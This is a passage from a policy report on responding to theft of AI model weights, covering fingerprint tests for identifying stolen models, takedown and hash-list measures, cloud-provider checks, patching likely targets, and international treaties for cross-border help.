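Shared mistakes are better evidence that one model was derived from another than shared correct answers, which any good model gives. A teacher might likewise suspect copying when two students make the same odd errors. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

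The main evaluation covered 56 models, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. The best of four older tests detected 19.4%, although one of the four reached 81.6% when every model received prompts in the same plain format. The models had at most 14 billion weights. Today's best models make few mistakes on such questions, so the test would need harder ones.

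Matching answers don't show that a seller has the weights. In the Corvane example, the seller's sample answers matched those from Corvane's own copy, but a fraudster could have got them by paying for an account and passing the questions to Corvane's model. Corvane should check its usage logs for those questions. Better still, it could ask the seller for the weights at a few hundred random positions, which someone with only an account couldn't supply.

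None of these three studies tested its method against a thief trying to hide a model's origin. Ritch says an attacker could hide it, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints thought to be robust. The detection rates would probably be lower for models whose origin a thief had tried to hide, so a negative result can't clear a suspect model.

### Screening a million models

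Suppose a hosting site screens 1,000,000 models for one stolen model, using a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models. It would get about 1,000 false matches and at most one true match.

| False-positive rate | False matches | Chance that a given match is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

The published tests have not yet made enough comparisons to show that they reach the bottom rows. If a test makes no mistakes in *n* comparisons, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 107 unrelated pairs in *modelDNA*, that is 2.8%, or up to 28,000 false matches among a million models. The real rate may be far lower, since the unrelated pairs scored well below the threshold, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million comparisons without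 a mistake.

The same test is much more useful for checking a tip. Suppose investigators already think there is a 10% chance that a particular file is the stolen model. With a detection rate of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a match raises that chance to about 99%:

(0.1 × 0.988) ÷ (0.1 × 0.988 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

Mass screening may still be worthwhile if the site treats a match as a reason to look closer. The site can first rule out files that are too small. Corvane 4 takes up 1.6 terabytes, or about 400 gigabytes if someone compresses each weight to half a byte, and very few uploads come close to either size. If 2,000 candidates remain, a 0.1% error rate produces two false matches, and Corvane can compare both with the original in full. The size filter would miss a drastically cut-down copy, but the fingerprint might miss it too.

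Cost is not a serious obstacle to screening hosted models. Ritch calculates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights costs $30, not counting the time to download them. At that rate, comparing a million such models would cost about $30,000. Hugging Face hosted nearly 3.3 million models of all kinds in November 2026. But a site can screen only the files it can read, and a careful thief would encrypt the model or keep it off public sites.

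### Which model it is

A match with a developer's model may not show which version someone stole, but fingerprints can sometimes be used to identify it. Ritch found eight models on Hugging Face whose listed parent was Qwen3-1.7B, a model already trained to follow instructions. Their weights were much closer to the base version from before that training, at an angle of about 0.004, compared with 0.287 for the listed parent. When two versions are too alike to tell apart, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie.

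The stolen version may also be missing from the register because the developer never deposited its fingerprint. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that those from the same series have similar patterns in their weights, even when the developer trained them separately. Older tests often missed this resemblance. Such a partial match could prompt a developer to check its unreleased models.

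A match between two models also doesn't show which came first. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) can distinguish true descendants from distilled models, but it doesn't establish the order or the owner either. A thief could publish an altered copy and accuse the victim of stealing it, so developers need dated proof that they had the model earlier.

### Who took it

Weights don't record who copied them. The evidence about the thief is in login records, network traffic, payments and the testimony of people involved.

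Marks can narrow the search for the source of a leak if every authorised copy has a different one. If Meta had given each researcher with access to LLaMA a separately marked copy, it could have checked whose copy had leaked. That researcher might still have been innocent, because someone could have broken into their computer. A thief who takes the developer's master copy would get none of these marks.

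Like uranium, models may also contain traces of how they were made. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six published models from four Chinese companies. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China. If a thief trained a stolen model further, similar traces might show what hardware they used. That could rule out some suspects, but thousands of organisations use the same chips.

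### Whether it was stolen or distilled

A distilled model can answer like the original without containing any of its weights. Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM, an older test that uses only a model's answers. The numbers below are median distances, where a smaller distance means the models are more alike. The two tests use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Relationship between the models | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (answers) |
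| --- | --- | --- |
| One is a fine-tuned copy of the other | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| One learned from the other's outputs | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated, same developer | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated, different developers | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Spanner can't distinguish a distilled model from an unrelated one. Ritch suggests adding a behaviour test, but the table gives little reason to think that PhyloLM could tell them apart. Unrelated models from the same developer looked more alike than distilled models and their teachers. There were only seven distilled pairs, and in those the median student was no closer to its teacher than the models the students started from were.

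Similar answers can have other causes too. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which were built from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. For each Nemotron model built from Qwen, on average 28.1% of the 100 models that behaved most like it were Qwen models, compared with 14.9% of the whole catalogue. But the share was also above the catalogue's, at 20.4%, for Nemotron models with Nvidia's own weights. Nvidia has used Qwen to generate training data, which may partly explain the resemblance.

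A clear match between two models' weights is strong evidence of copying, and distillation alone wouldn't produce it. If the models' answers match but their weights don't, the cause could be distillation, shared training data or a heavily altered copy. Investigators who can see only the answers usually can't tell theft from distillation, and would need the developer's usage logs or a legal order to inspect the weights.

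Proving that a model was copied doesn't prove that it was stolen, because the holder may have had permission. Most descendants of an open-weight model are legal. A match with a model that the developer never released is much more suspicious, because such a model has few legitimate holders. The developer can check the holder against a short list of staff, customers and contractors.

### A library that doesn't give away the original

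Investigators could check a suspect model against a library of fingerprints without owners having to hand over their models. Cisco already publishes fingerprints of about 150 base models for anyone to use. Each fingerprint in *modelDNA* takes up about 1.5 megabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of the model it describes.

A public library of fingerprints suits published models, but developers of secret models have two reasons to avoid it. First, fingerprints can reveal how someone made a model. Bin Adil and Aamir used them to work out the proportions of the models blended into a single one, in one case to within about 0.01 of the published figures. Second, a thief could use public fingerprints to check whether an altered copy was still recognisable.

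The nuclear libraries suggest a better arrangement for secret models. *A Concept for National Nuclear Forensic Libraries* proposes that each country keep information on its own material and use it to investigate smuggling. For AI, the national agency that receives theft reports could hold the fingerprints and answer queries:

1. Before any theft, the developer deposits a dated fingerprint of every version worth stealing, including internal ones.
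2. A hosting site or foreign agency that finds a suspicious model calculates its fingerprint with the same software and sends only that.
3. The agency replies "match", "no match" or "inconclusive", along with the test's error rate.
4. After a match, the developer compares the suspect with the original in full, on a machine that neither side can copy from.

The agency should log queries to the registry and limit who can send them, or a thief could use it as if it were public. Whoever holds the suspect model shouldn't calculate its fingerprint, because they could submit one from a different model. For services that reveal only a model's answers, the agency could give an inspector a few secret questions to ask, and replace the questions after use.

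Countries would also have to agree on the software. Spanner's results depend on which tokens it uses, and changing *modelDNA*'s sampling settings makes every stored fingerprint useless. A register would need to keep the same methods for years at a time and ask developers for new fingerprints whenever it changed them. Cryptography could in principle let two parties compare secret fingerprints without revealing them to each other, but having a trusted agency compare them is simpler to start with.

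Dated deposits would also help against false accusations. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists false ownership claims among the weaknesses of existing fingerprints. A company that can choose its evidence after seeing a rival's model may find a meaningless resemblance. It couldn't choose its evidence this way if it had to deposit its fingerprint beforehand and the agency chose the test.

A neutral agency would have been useful in July 2025, when an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied this, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

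## Limiting the use and spread of a stolen model

Once a model's weights have leaked, nobody can show that every copy is gone, so a response team needs a more modest goal than recovery. It can reduce the number of people who get the model, slow its spread and limit the damage that the remaining holders can do. These measures can partly contain a leak. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is right that nobody can recall weights after their release, but too pessimistic in saying that nobody can contain them.

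The measures don't have to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose takedowns stop 60% of the people who would otherwise get the file, checks by cloud companies stop half of the rest from running it, and software fixes block 80% of the attacks that remain. The harm left is then 4% of what it would have been:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04

In practice more would remain, because people who get past the first obstacle are more likely than average to get past the others. A spy agency with its own data centres can ignore the first two obstacles, so only the fixes help against it.

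| Measure | Who acts | Legal basis | How soon | Which thief it works against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off access and change keys | The developer and any company hosting the weights | Ownership, or the hosting contract | Minutes to hours | Any, if the copying is still going on or the thief might return |
| Preserve evidence | The developer, its suppliers and the police | Contract, or a police order to keep records | The same day | Insiders and criminals |
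| Alert hosting sites | The developer or the national agency | The site's terms, or copyright | Hours to days | People spreading a public leak |
| Alert cloud companies | The national agency | The company's terms, or sanctions | Days | Criminals and businesses that rent chips |
| Warn likely targets | The national agency | None needed | About a day | Criminals and states |
| Strengthen defences | Software makers and their customers | Usually none needed | Days to months | Any |

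Wasil and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which "triggers" should activate an emergency plan. Each measure should probably have its own trigger, because a false alarm does more harm with some measures than with others. Changing keys unnecessarily may waste a day of the developer's time, so reasonable suspicion is enough. A takedown should require stronger evidence, because a mistaken one hurts other people.

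### The first hours

If the thief is still copying the file, the developer may be able to stop the transfer before it finishes. A 2-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, so blocking the connection after two hours leaves the thief with 45% of the file.

The developer also has to check every other way in. In June 2026 an extortion group called FulcrumSec said it had stolen 1.3 terabytes of data from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. According to Information Age, the group said 1.06 terabytes of this was 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's Hugging Face accounts. The group claimed that Novo's security team first detected it about two weeks after it got into the company's GitHub accounts, but that nobody noticed its access to Hugging Face until it contacted Novo. Novo has confirmed unauthorised access to some internal systems but not the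 theft of models.

Changing keys and passwords can take a long time at a large company. Greig reported on 10 November that Fireworks AI was still working to revoke compromised credentials, five weeks after it discovered the first breach. Some of those credentials may have come from the second breach, in late October.

Closing accounts is enough when the intruder never had the weights, as in the Mythos case that Davies (2026) describes in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*.

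Switching off a computer can destroy evidence, because it erases the working memory, which may hold the intruder's tools or passwords. It is usually better to disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running until investigators have copied the memory and the disk. Suppliers routinely delete old logs, but police in the United States can require a communications or cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request once. For Corvane, the most urgent request would go to the company that rented out the machine that received the file.

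### A takedown that removed too much

The best-documented recent attempt to remove leaked AI material from a hosting site involved code rather than model weights. When Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026, users copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the faulty release and sent GitHub a removal demand under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law on removing copyrighted material from websites.

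The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* and Freire's *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright* overstate the takedown's success when they say that Anthropic got more than 8,000 copies removed. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, explains that many of the 8,100 disabled repositories (project folders) were legitimate copies of material that Anthropic had deliberately made public. Within hours the company narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 copies of it, about 1.2% of those disabled, and GitHub could restore the others.

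Jenkins and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* also refer to 8,100 separate notices. But GitHub received only 2,661 DMCA notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, so 8,100 is more likely the number of repositories.

The takedown didn't stop people from using what had leaked. Overnight a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. The rewrite, Claw-Code, collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online at the end of April. Whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright is untested.

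A takedown of weights might last longer. The nearest equivalent to Claw-Code would be a model distilled from the stolen one, which neither a file hash nor a weight fingerprint would match. But distilling a very capable model takes far more time and computing power than rewriting a program overnight. Weights are also harder to share. The leaked Claude Code file was 59.8 megabytes, and a 2-terabyte model is about 33,000 times larger. If 1,000 people downloaded it from one site, sending those 2 petabytes would cost the site $100,000 at an illustrative five cents per gigabyte. Few sites would pay that for an anonymous user. BitTorrent, which LLaMA's leaker used, avoids this cost.

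### What a hosting site has to obey

A hosting site can remove a stolen model fastest under its own terms, because it doesn't have to wait for a legal complaint, but enforcement varies. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

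Copyright is slower and less certain. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, a user who is asked to change part of a repository has about one business day to do so before GitHub disables it. The copyright owner can also lose time by submitting a badly completed takedown notice. Claude Code's source had leaked once before, in February 2025, according to Fortune. The notice that Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub that March was a revised version, because GitHub had asked for changes to the first. A developer could avoid such revisions by agreeing on the wording with the main sites in advance.

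It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights. American courts have refused to protect works with no human author. Jenkins raises this problem for Claude Code, about 90% of which Claude reportedly wrote, and it seems worse for weights, because a training program sets every number. Sites tend to comply with takedown notices anyway, because the DMCA protects them from liability if they act promptly, and they don't have to wait for a judge. This makes a notice useful to a developer with a doubtful copyright, and also to anyone who wants to remove a competitor's model.

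Trade secret law suits stolen weights better, because it protects valuable information that the owner has tried to keep secret, whether or not a human wrote it. A developer can use it to sue the thief, or someone who knowingly passes the weights on. It is much weaker against hosting sites, because American law shields websites from most liability for what their users post. That shield has an exception for intellectual property claims, but Congress specified that the federal trade secret law doesn't count as intellectual property law for this purpose. Wide publication may also end the secrecy that the claim depends on.

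Users can upload a model banned on one site to another. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Developers and sites therefore need a way to block the same file on every site at once.

### Shared lists of forbidden files

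Websites already use hashes to block known images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assesses images and gives technology companies a list of their hashes. When a user uploads a file, a company can calculate its hash and block it if the hash is on the list, without anyone having to look at the image again. The IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year. Fifty-four members subscribed to the list.

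A hash list for stolen models would be far smaller than the IWF's. A 2-terabyte model stored in 5-gigabyte files would need 400 hashes, so fifty such models would need 20,000, or about 0.6% of the IWF's total.

Using the same method, the national agency could also send Corvane's hashes to hosting sites on 3 March while keeping the company's name secret, since a hash doesn't identify the file's owner. The sites would then be ready to block the files before the seller appeared.

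But exact matching is as easy to evade with images as with models. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* notes that altering one pixel gives an image a new hash. Companies also use a second kind of hash that stays similar when an image changes slightly. The weight fingerprints would serve that purpose for models.

The abuse-image system also shows that blocking known files doesn't end the supply. NCMEC, the American centre for reporting such material, received 21.3 million reports with more than 61.8 million files in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Much of the difficulty is that offenders keep producing new images. A stolen model is one fixed set of files, so it is easier to block, at least until someone alters it.

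Abuse images, however, have a much clearer legal status than model weights. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, so a hosting site has no reason to hesitate when an upload matches a listed image. It often isn't a crime to possess somebody else's model weights, and the uploader may claim to have permission. Hosting sites should therefore block a listed model at once but let the uploader appeal to the agency.

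Removal after publication is slower. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse images, says in its *Annual Report* that removal takes as little as 1.4 days where it has a local member and up to 41 days elsewhere. These are extremes rather than averages, and countries with hotlines may also have better policing, which could explain some of the gap. Someone with a fast connection can download a 2-terabyte model in 4.4 hours, well within even 1.4 days, so blocking the upload is far more useful than removing the file later.

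### Criminal sellers

Criminals who steal a model may try to sell it before they publish it. The hackers who took 450 code repositories from the French AI company Mistral asked for about $25,000 and threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. After the hacking group FulcrumSec failed to get the $25 million it demanded from Novo Nordisk, it said it was exploring selling parts of the data, according to Insurance Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk and Attempted $25M Extortion* (2026).

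FulcrumSec released three of Novo's models as samples. Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* reports the group's claim that a later release contained 30 models and 70 datasets. If the two sets of models don't overlap, the group has now published all 33. There doesn't seem to be any public report of anyone successfully removing them.

If Novo had paid, it would have received only a promise that nobody could check. The group said it had kept its word to withhold some people's personal details even though Novo didn't pay. Criminals' promises therefore aren't always worthless, but they are a poor basis for containing a dangerous model.

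The hackers said that 99% of what the models could do was "over our heads" and that they would need experts to find out how powerful the models were. The delay while they find experts could help defenders if the stolen model is specialised, as Novo's chemistry and cell-imaging models are. It wouldn't help with a general model, because the thieves could ask the model how to use it.

A takedown notice has no effect on a criminal forum, but the police can sometimes shut it down. According to the US Department of Justice, officers in 14 countries acted against LeakBase, a forum for stolen data, on 3 and 4 March. They closed it, seized its data and two of its domains, and carried out searches, arrests or interviews in eight of the countries. The seized data may identify buyers. Such an operation can punish people who trade a stolen model and discourage others, but it takes so much preparation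 that it would rarely stop the first sales.

Sanctions can make it harder for people who sell a stolen model to spend the money they make or rent chips. The US Treasury can freeze a foreign hacker's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with the hacker. A company can face a civil fine for dealing with a sanctioned person even if it didn't know who the customer was, which gives cloud companies a reason to check their customers' identities. But the government has to identify the hacker first, which may take months.

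### How many chips it takes

A thief with chips newer than the H100 can load a 2-terabyte model onto fewer than 25 of them. Compressing the model reduces the number further but lowers its quality somewhat.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Full model, 2 TB | Half size, 1 TB | Quarter size, 500 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 25 chips | 13 chips | 7 chips |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15 chips | 8 chips | 4 chips |
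| B300 | 288 GB | 7 chips | 4 chips | 2 chips |

These are the minimum numbers for loading the model. Running it also takes memory for each conversation. Companies usually rent out H100s in servers of eight, so a sensible minimum for the full model would be four servers, or 32 chips in total. Together they have 2.56 terabytes of memory, which leaves 560 gigabytes for conversations. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $58,000 a month.

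To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory. If the model uses all its weights each time, memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. Each H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so 32 of them can read 107 terabytes a second, enough to go through the 2 terabytes of weights about 54 times. Each pass can produce one token for every conversation in progress. With 50 conversations, that is at most 2,700 tokens a second, and perhaps 900 in practice.

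Now suppose the thief wants to run a popular service with a million daily users, each receiving 10,000 tokens a day. That is 10 billion tokens a day, or about 116,000 a second:

116,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 129 groups of 32 chips ≈ 4,100 chips

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. Kembery gives the example of Databricks' DBRX, which has 132 billion weights in total. Such a model still needs enough memory for all its weights, but the popular service would need fewer chips.

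A criminal group with a stolen model can run 50 conversations or 50 automated hacking attempts at once for about the cost of a small office. One server is enough if it has the newest chips. A mass-market service takes thousands of chips, and it would be hard to rent that many without anyone asking who the customer was.

### What cloud companies can check

A rule requiring cloud companies to investigate anyone renting 1,000 or more chips would catch the popular service but miss the gang. A threshold of eight chips would cover a huge number of ordinary AI businesses. Kembery points out that few organisations have very large data centres, so regulators can watch those without bothering everyone else. This argument supports close checks on the largest customers but doesn't help find a thief with one server.

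The type of computing work is no better a guide to finding a stolen model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when foreigners used their services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would be useful after a theft, but the training reports wouldn't, because the thief already has a trained model.

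Two levels of checking would work better. Cloud companies would verify the identity of anyone who rents, for more than a few days, enough connected chips to hold a very large model, and keep a record of the rental. They would look more closely only after the national agency told them of a theft, and only for a limited time. The alert should give the size of the file, when it was stolen and any known addresses it went to. A cloud company can check much of this against its billing and traffic records, without opening its customers' files.

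Suppose 20,000 customers rent enough chips to run the stolen model. If 2% of them opened their accounts after the theft, 400 remain. If 5% of those received an unusually large transfer from outside, roughly the size of the model, 20 remain, which is few enough for staff to contact. These percentages are invented to illustrate why an alert with details is more useful than a general duty to look for suspicious customers. The filter would miss a thief who used an old account or uploaded the file in small pieces.

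Cloud companies can refuse service under their own contracts, so they don't have to prove a crime. They should ask the customer for an explanation before cutting off anything important, since a hospital or a research group might be among the 20.

Such checks miss anyone with a private cluster, and critics can fairly object that they also burden many lawful users. A government with its own data centres never becomes a customer, and a gang can buy a server instead of renting one, or use somebody else's chips without permission. The Fireworks attackers ran their own job on the company's development machines, and the provider of those machines would have seen only a legitimate customer.

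Identity checks would add little burden for businesses that rent large numbers of chips, because they already sign contracts and pay invoices. Constantly inspecting everyone's workloads would be much more intrusive, exposing trade secrets and personal data to catch very few thieves. The case for identity checks is therefore good when the stolen model is large, weak when it fits on one or two chips, and hopeless when the thief is a major power. Companies that rent out chips should also expect some thieves to go to foreign competitors, which is a reason to coordinate the alerts between countries.

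### Fixing what the model can attack

The most useful precedent is the leak of hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of the tools in August 2016, tried to auction others with little success, and released a collection for free on 14 April 2017. One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files.

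Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, on 14 March. The NSA had reportedly warned the company after learning that the tool was no longer secret. The update protected any computer that had it, even though nobody could take EternalBlue back.

Many computers still didn't have the update on 12 May, 59 days after its release, when a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread across more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that ran hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service. The infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The damage would have been worse if a researcher hadn't stopped the program by registering a web address that it checked.

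On 27 June another program, NotPetya, used the same flaw and caused damage that an American official later put at about $10 billion. It also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to spread to others on the same network, including ones with the update, so an organisation that had updated nearly all its machines could still lose most of them.

Warnings should therefore go to particular organisations and tell them what to do. A hospital could act on a warning that attackers may soon exploit a particular kind of file-sharing software, with a link to the update and a date to install it by, but not on a warning that only says a powerful AI model has been stolen. The agency can send the more specific warning without naming the developer or confirming a theft. It should start with organisations where an attack could kill people, such as hospitals and power companies, and those that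 many others depend on, such as software suppliers.

Unlike EternalBlue, a stolen model can find new flaws, so no single update can make it harmless. But the developer still has the model, and usually far more chips than the thief. If the developer uses 4,000 H100s to look for flaws and the thief has 32, the developer can do about 125 times as much searching. It should start with the software the likely targets use, since the flaws its copy finds easily are probably the ones the thief will find first. Mozilla's work with Mythos shows that a model can help a software maker find hundreds of flaws before attackers do.

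WannaCry showed that finding a flaw doesn't protect machines until the fix is installed. An update can help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and AI models make that comparison faster. Software makers should install updates automatically where they can. Where they can't, as with some hospital equipment, the owner may have to disconnect the machine or put it behind another layer of protection until someone has tested the fix.

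Other dangerous abilities need different defences. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the agency would warn companies that make DNA to order and ask them to check orders and customers more carefully. If it were unusually good at impersonating people, banks could require a second check on large transfers. These measures are slower and less complete than a software update, because they depend on many companies changing how they work.

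A state that steals a model for spying will probably use it quietly, and nobody may be able to prove that it has a copy. Fixes still work against such a state because they don't depend on knowing who the thief is. They would also be useful if the suspected theft turned out to be a badly documented backup.

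## Asking other countries for help after a theft

Someone who steals a model will often send it first to a rented machine abroad, where the victim's police have no authority. Only the government there can seize the machine or order the rental company to keep its records. Treaties on nuclear emergencies and computer crime both set out how one country asks another for help. The nuclear emergency treaties apply even if nobody has committed a crime, and the cybercrime treaties include quick ways to stop a company from deleting evidence.

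### Three nuclear treaties

The first of the two 1986 treaties, the Early Notification Convention, requires notice of accidents that may spread dangerous radiation across a border. It has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The country responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk, then send details such as the cause, the amount released and the weather, which affects where the radiation will drift. It only has to send the data it has at the time, and adds more later, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

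The Assistance Convention lets a country ask for help even if the emergency began elsewhere. A member that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to help, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

Only the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979 and amended in 2005, deals with theft. The amended text (Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*) requires members, within the limits of their national law, to help recover stolen material "to the maximum feasible extent" if the victim asks. The convention covers only plutonium and uranium in peaceful use, so it doesn't apply to a stolen caesium gauge or warhead.

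| | Early notification | Assistance | Physical protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An accident that may spread dangerous radiation across a border | A country needs help in a nuclear or radiological emergency | Theft of nuclear material, or a credible threat of it |
| Who tells whom | The country responsible tells the IAEA and the countries at risk | The country in need asks other members or the IAEA | The country that learns of it tells those that seem to be concerned and, where appropriate, the IAEA |
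| Who directs the help | Not covered | The requesting country, on its own territory | The countries involved decide |
| Who pays | Not covered | The requesting country, unless the helper waives the cost | The countries involved decide |
| What is confidential | Anything the sender gives in confidence | Confidential information that either side learns through the help | Anything given in confidence, which the recipient can pass on only with consent |

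Under the physical protection treaty, the victim's government decides which countries seem to be concerned and tells them about the theft. This rule suits stolen weights well, because the government could warn the country where the file went without telling the suspected thief.

The Assistance Convention settles in advance some disputes that could delay help. Unless the countries agree otherwise, the requesting country can't sue the helpers for damage they cause on its territory, and it has to handle claims from anyone else. These rules don't cover wilful misconduct, and countries can opt out of them when they join. A cloud company abroad would want similar protection before disconnecting a customer at a foreign government's request, in case it disconnected the wrong one.

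The rule on who directs the help would have to change. In a radiological emergency, the helpers usually travel to the victim's country, so that country's government is in charge. After a model theft, the victim needs someone to act on a machine in the helper's country, so the helper's authorities would have to direct that work.

### The emergency website and the register of teams

Both 1986 conventions require each member to name a contact who is always available. These contacts exchange urgent messages through the IAEA's round-the-clock website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). According to the IAEA, they can use it whether an emergency results from an accident, negligence or a deliberate act.

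The Assistance Convention also requires members to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend. The IAEA keeps a register for this, called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), where countries list teams by skill, such as finding lost sources, measuring radiation or treating patients. Some teams travel, and others analyse samples or data from home. When a country asks for help, the IAEA can look for suitable teams and help the countries agree on a plan.

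A similar register for stolen weights could list people able to examine a seized server, compare model fingerprints or trace payments. Most of them could work remotely. But many of the best experts work for AI developers, which compete with the victim and could learn its secrets while helping. The register should therefore favour government teams and independent firms, which should have to follow the Assistance Convention's rule that helpers use confidential information only to provide the agreed help.

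The IAEA calls the reporting system of its trafficking database "entirely separate and independent" from the emergency channels. This separation makes sense because a database report should be accurate and can wait until officials have checked it, while an emergency message has to reach people on duty immediately, even if some of it turns out to be wrong. A government may also want help from one neighbour without reporting the theft to 145 states.

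An official might use one channel and assume that this covers the other. The IAEA reduces this risk by telling the database's points of contact to be familiar with their country's emergency duties as well. A scheme for stolen models could also save officials work by copying the facts from the emergency message into the later report.

### The stolen truck in Mexico

Early on 2 December 2013, armed men stole a truck at a service station near Mexico City. It was carrying a cobalt-60 source from a hospital in Tijuana to a storage site for radioactive waste. The source had been used to treat cancer and could kill someone who stayed close to it without shielding.

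Mexico's nuclear regulator reported the theft to the IAEA, which announced it on 4 December. The same day, searchers found the radioactive source in a field near the town of Hueypoxtla. Somebody had taken it out of its shielding, so the authorities closed off the area. Specialists got it safely into a container on 10 December, eight days after the theft. The thieves probably wanted the truck and did not know what was in it.

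None of the three treaties obliged Mexico to tell anyone. The theft hadn't caused a release that threatened another country, and the physical protection treaty doesn't cover cobalt. Mexico could have requested help under the Assistance Convention, but its own authorities ran the search and recovery. The quick notice let neighbouring countries watch their borders, though it doesn't seem to have led searchers to the source.

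The search worked because there was one source, it gave off radiation, and the thieves left it in a field. None of this is true of a stolen file that has spread, so international help after a model theft has to focus on finding out who received it.

### Preserving evidence in another country

The main treaty for requesting this kind of help is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The treaty had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The parties include the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China or Russia.

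Each member must have a contact available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. If a stolen file went to a rented server in another member state, the victim's government could ask that country's contact to have the server's data preserved. The request has to give:

- the authority making it
- the offence and a short summary of the facts
- the data to preserve and how they relate to the offence
- whatever is known about who holds the data or where the computer is
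- why preservation is necessary
- that a formal request to search, seize or disclose the data will follow

The data must then stay in place for at least 60 days, and longer if the formal request arrives in that time. The foreign police don't get to see the data until the formal request is answered, which takes much longer. A 2014 Council of Europe review found that answers typically took six to 24 months.

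The convention has a faster procedure for tracing a communication across borders. If the preserved records show that a provider in a third country also carried the communication, the country holding the records must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider and the route. Investigators can then send their next request to the third country without waiting for the contents of the first server.

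Preservation depends on national law. The Council of Europe's treaty requires members to let their authorities order it and to make recipients keep the order secret for a time. But by the end of 2025 only 54% of the world's states had specific powers for electronic evidence broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Elsewhere, police may have to rely on general search powers, which can be slower.

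A newer protocol would let authorities get information about a customer directly from a provider in another country, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence* adds that it provides for rapid assistance in emergencies. By June, four countries had ratified the protocol, which needs five to take effect. Its emergency rules require a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, which the theft of a model may not pose by itself.

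### The UN cybercrime convention

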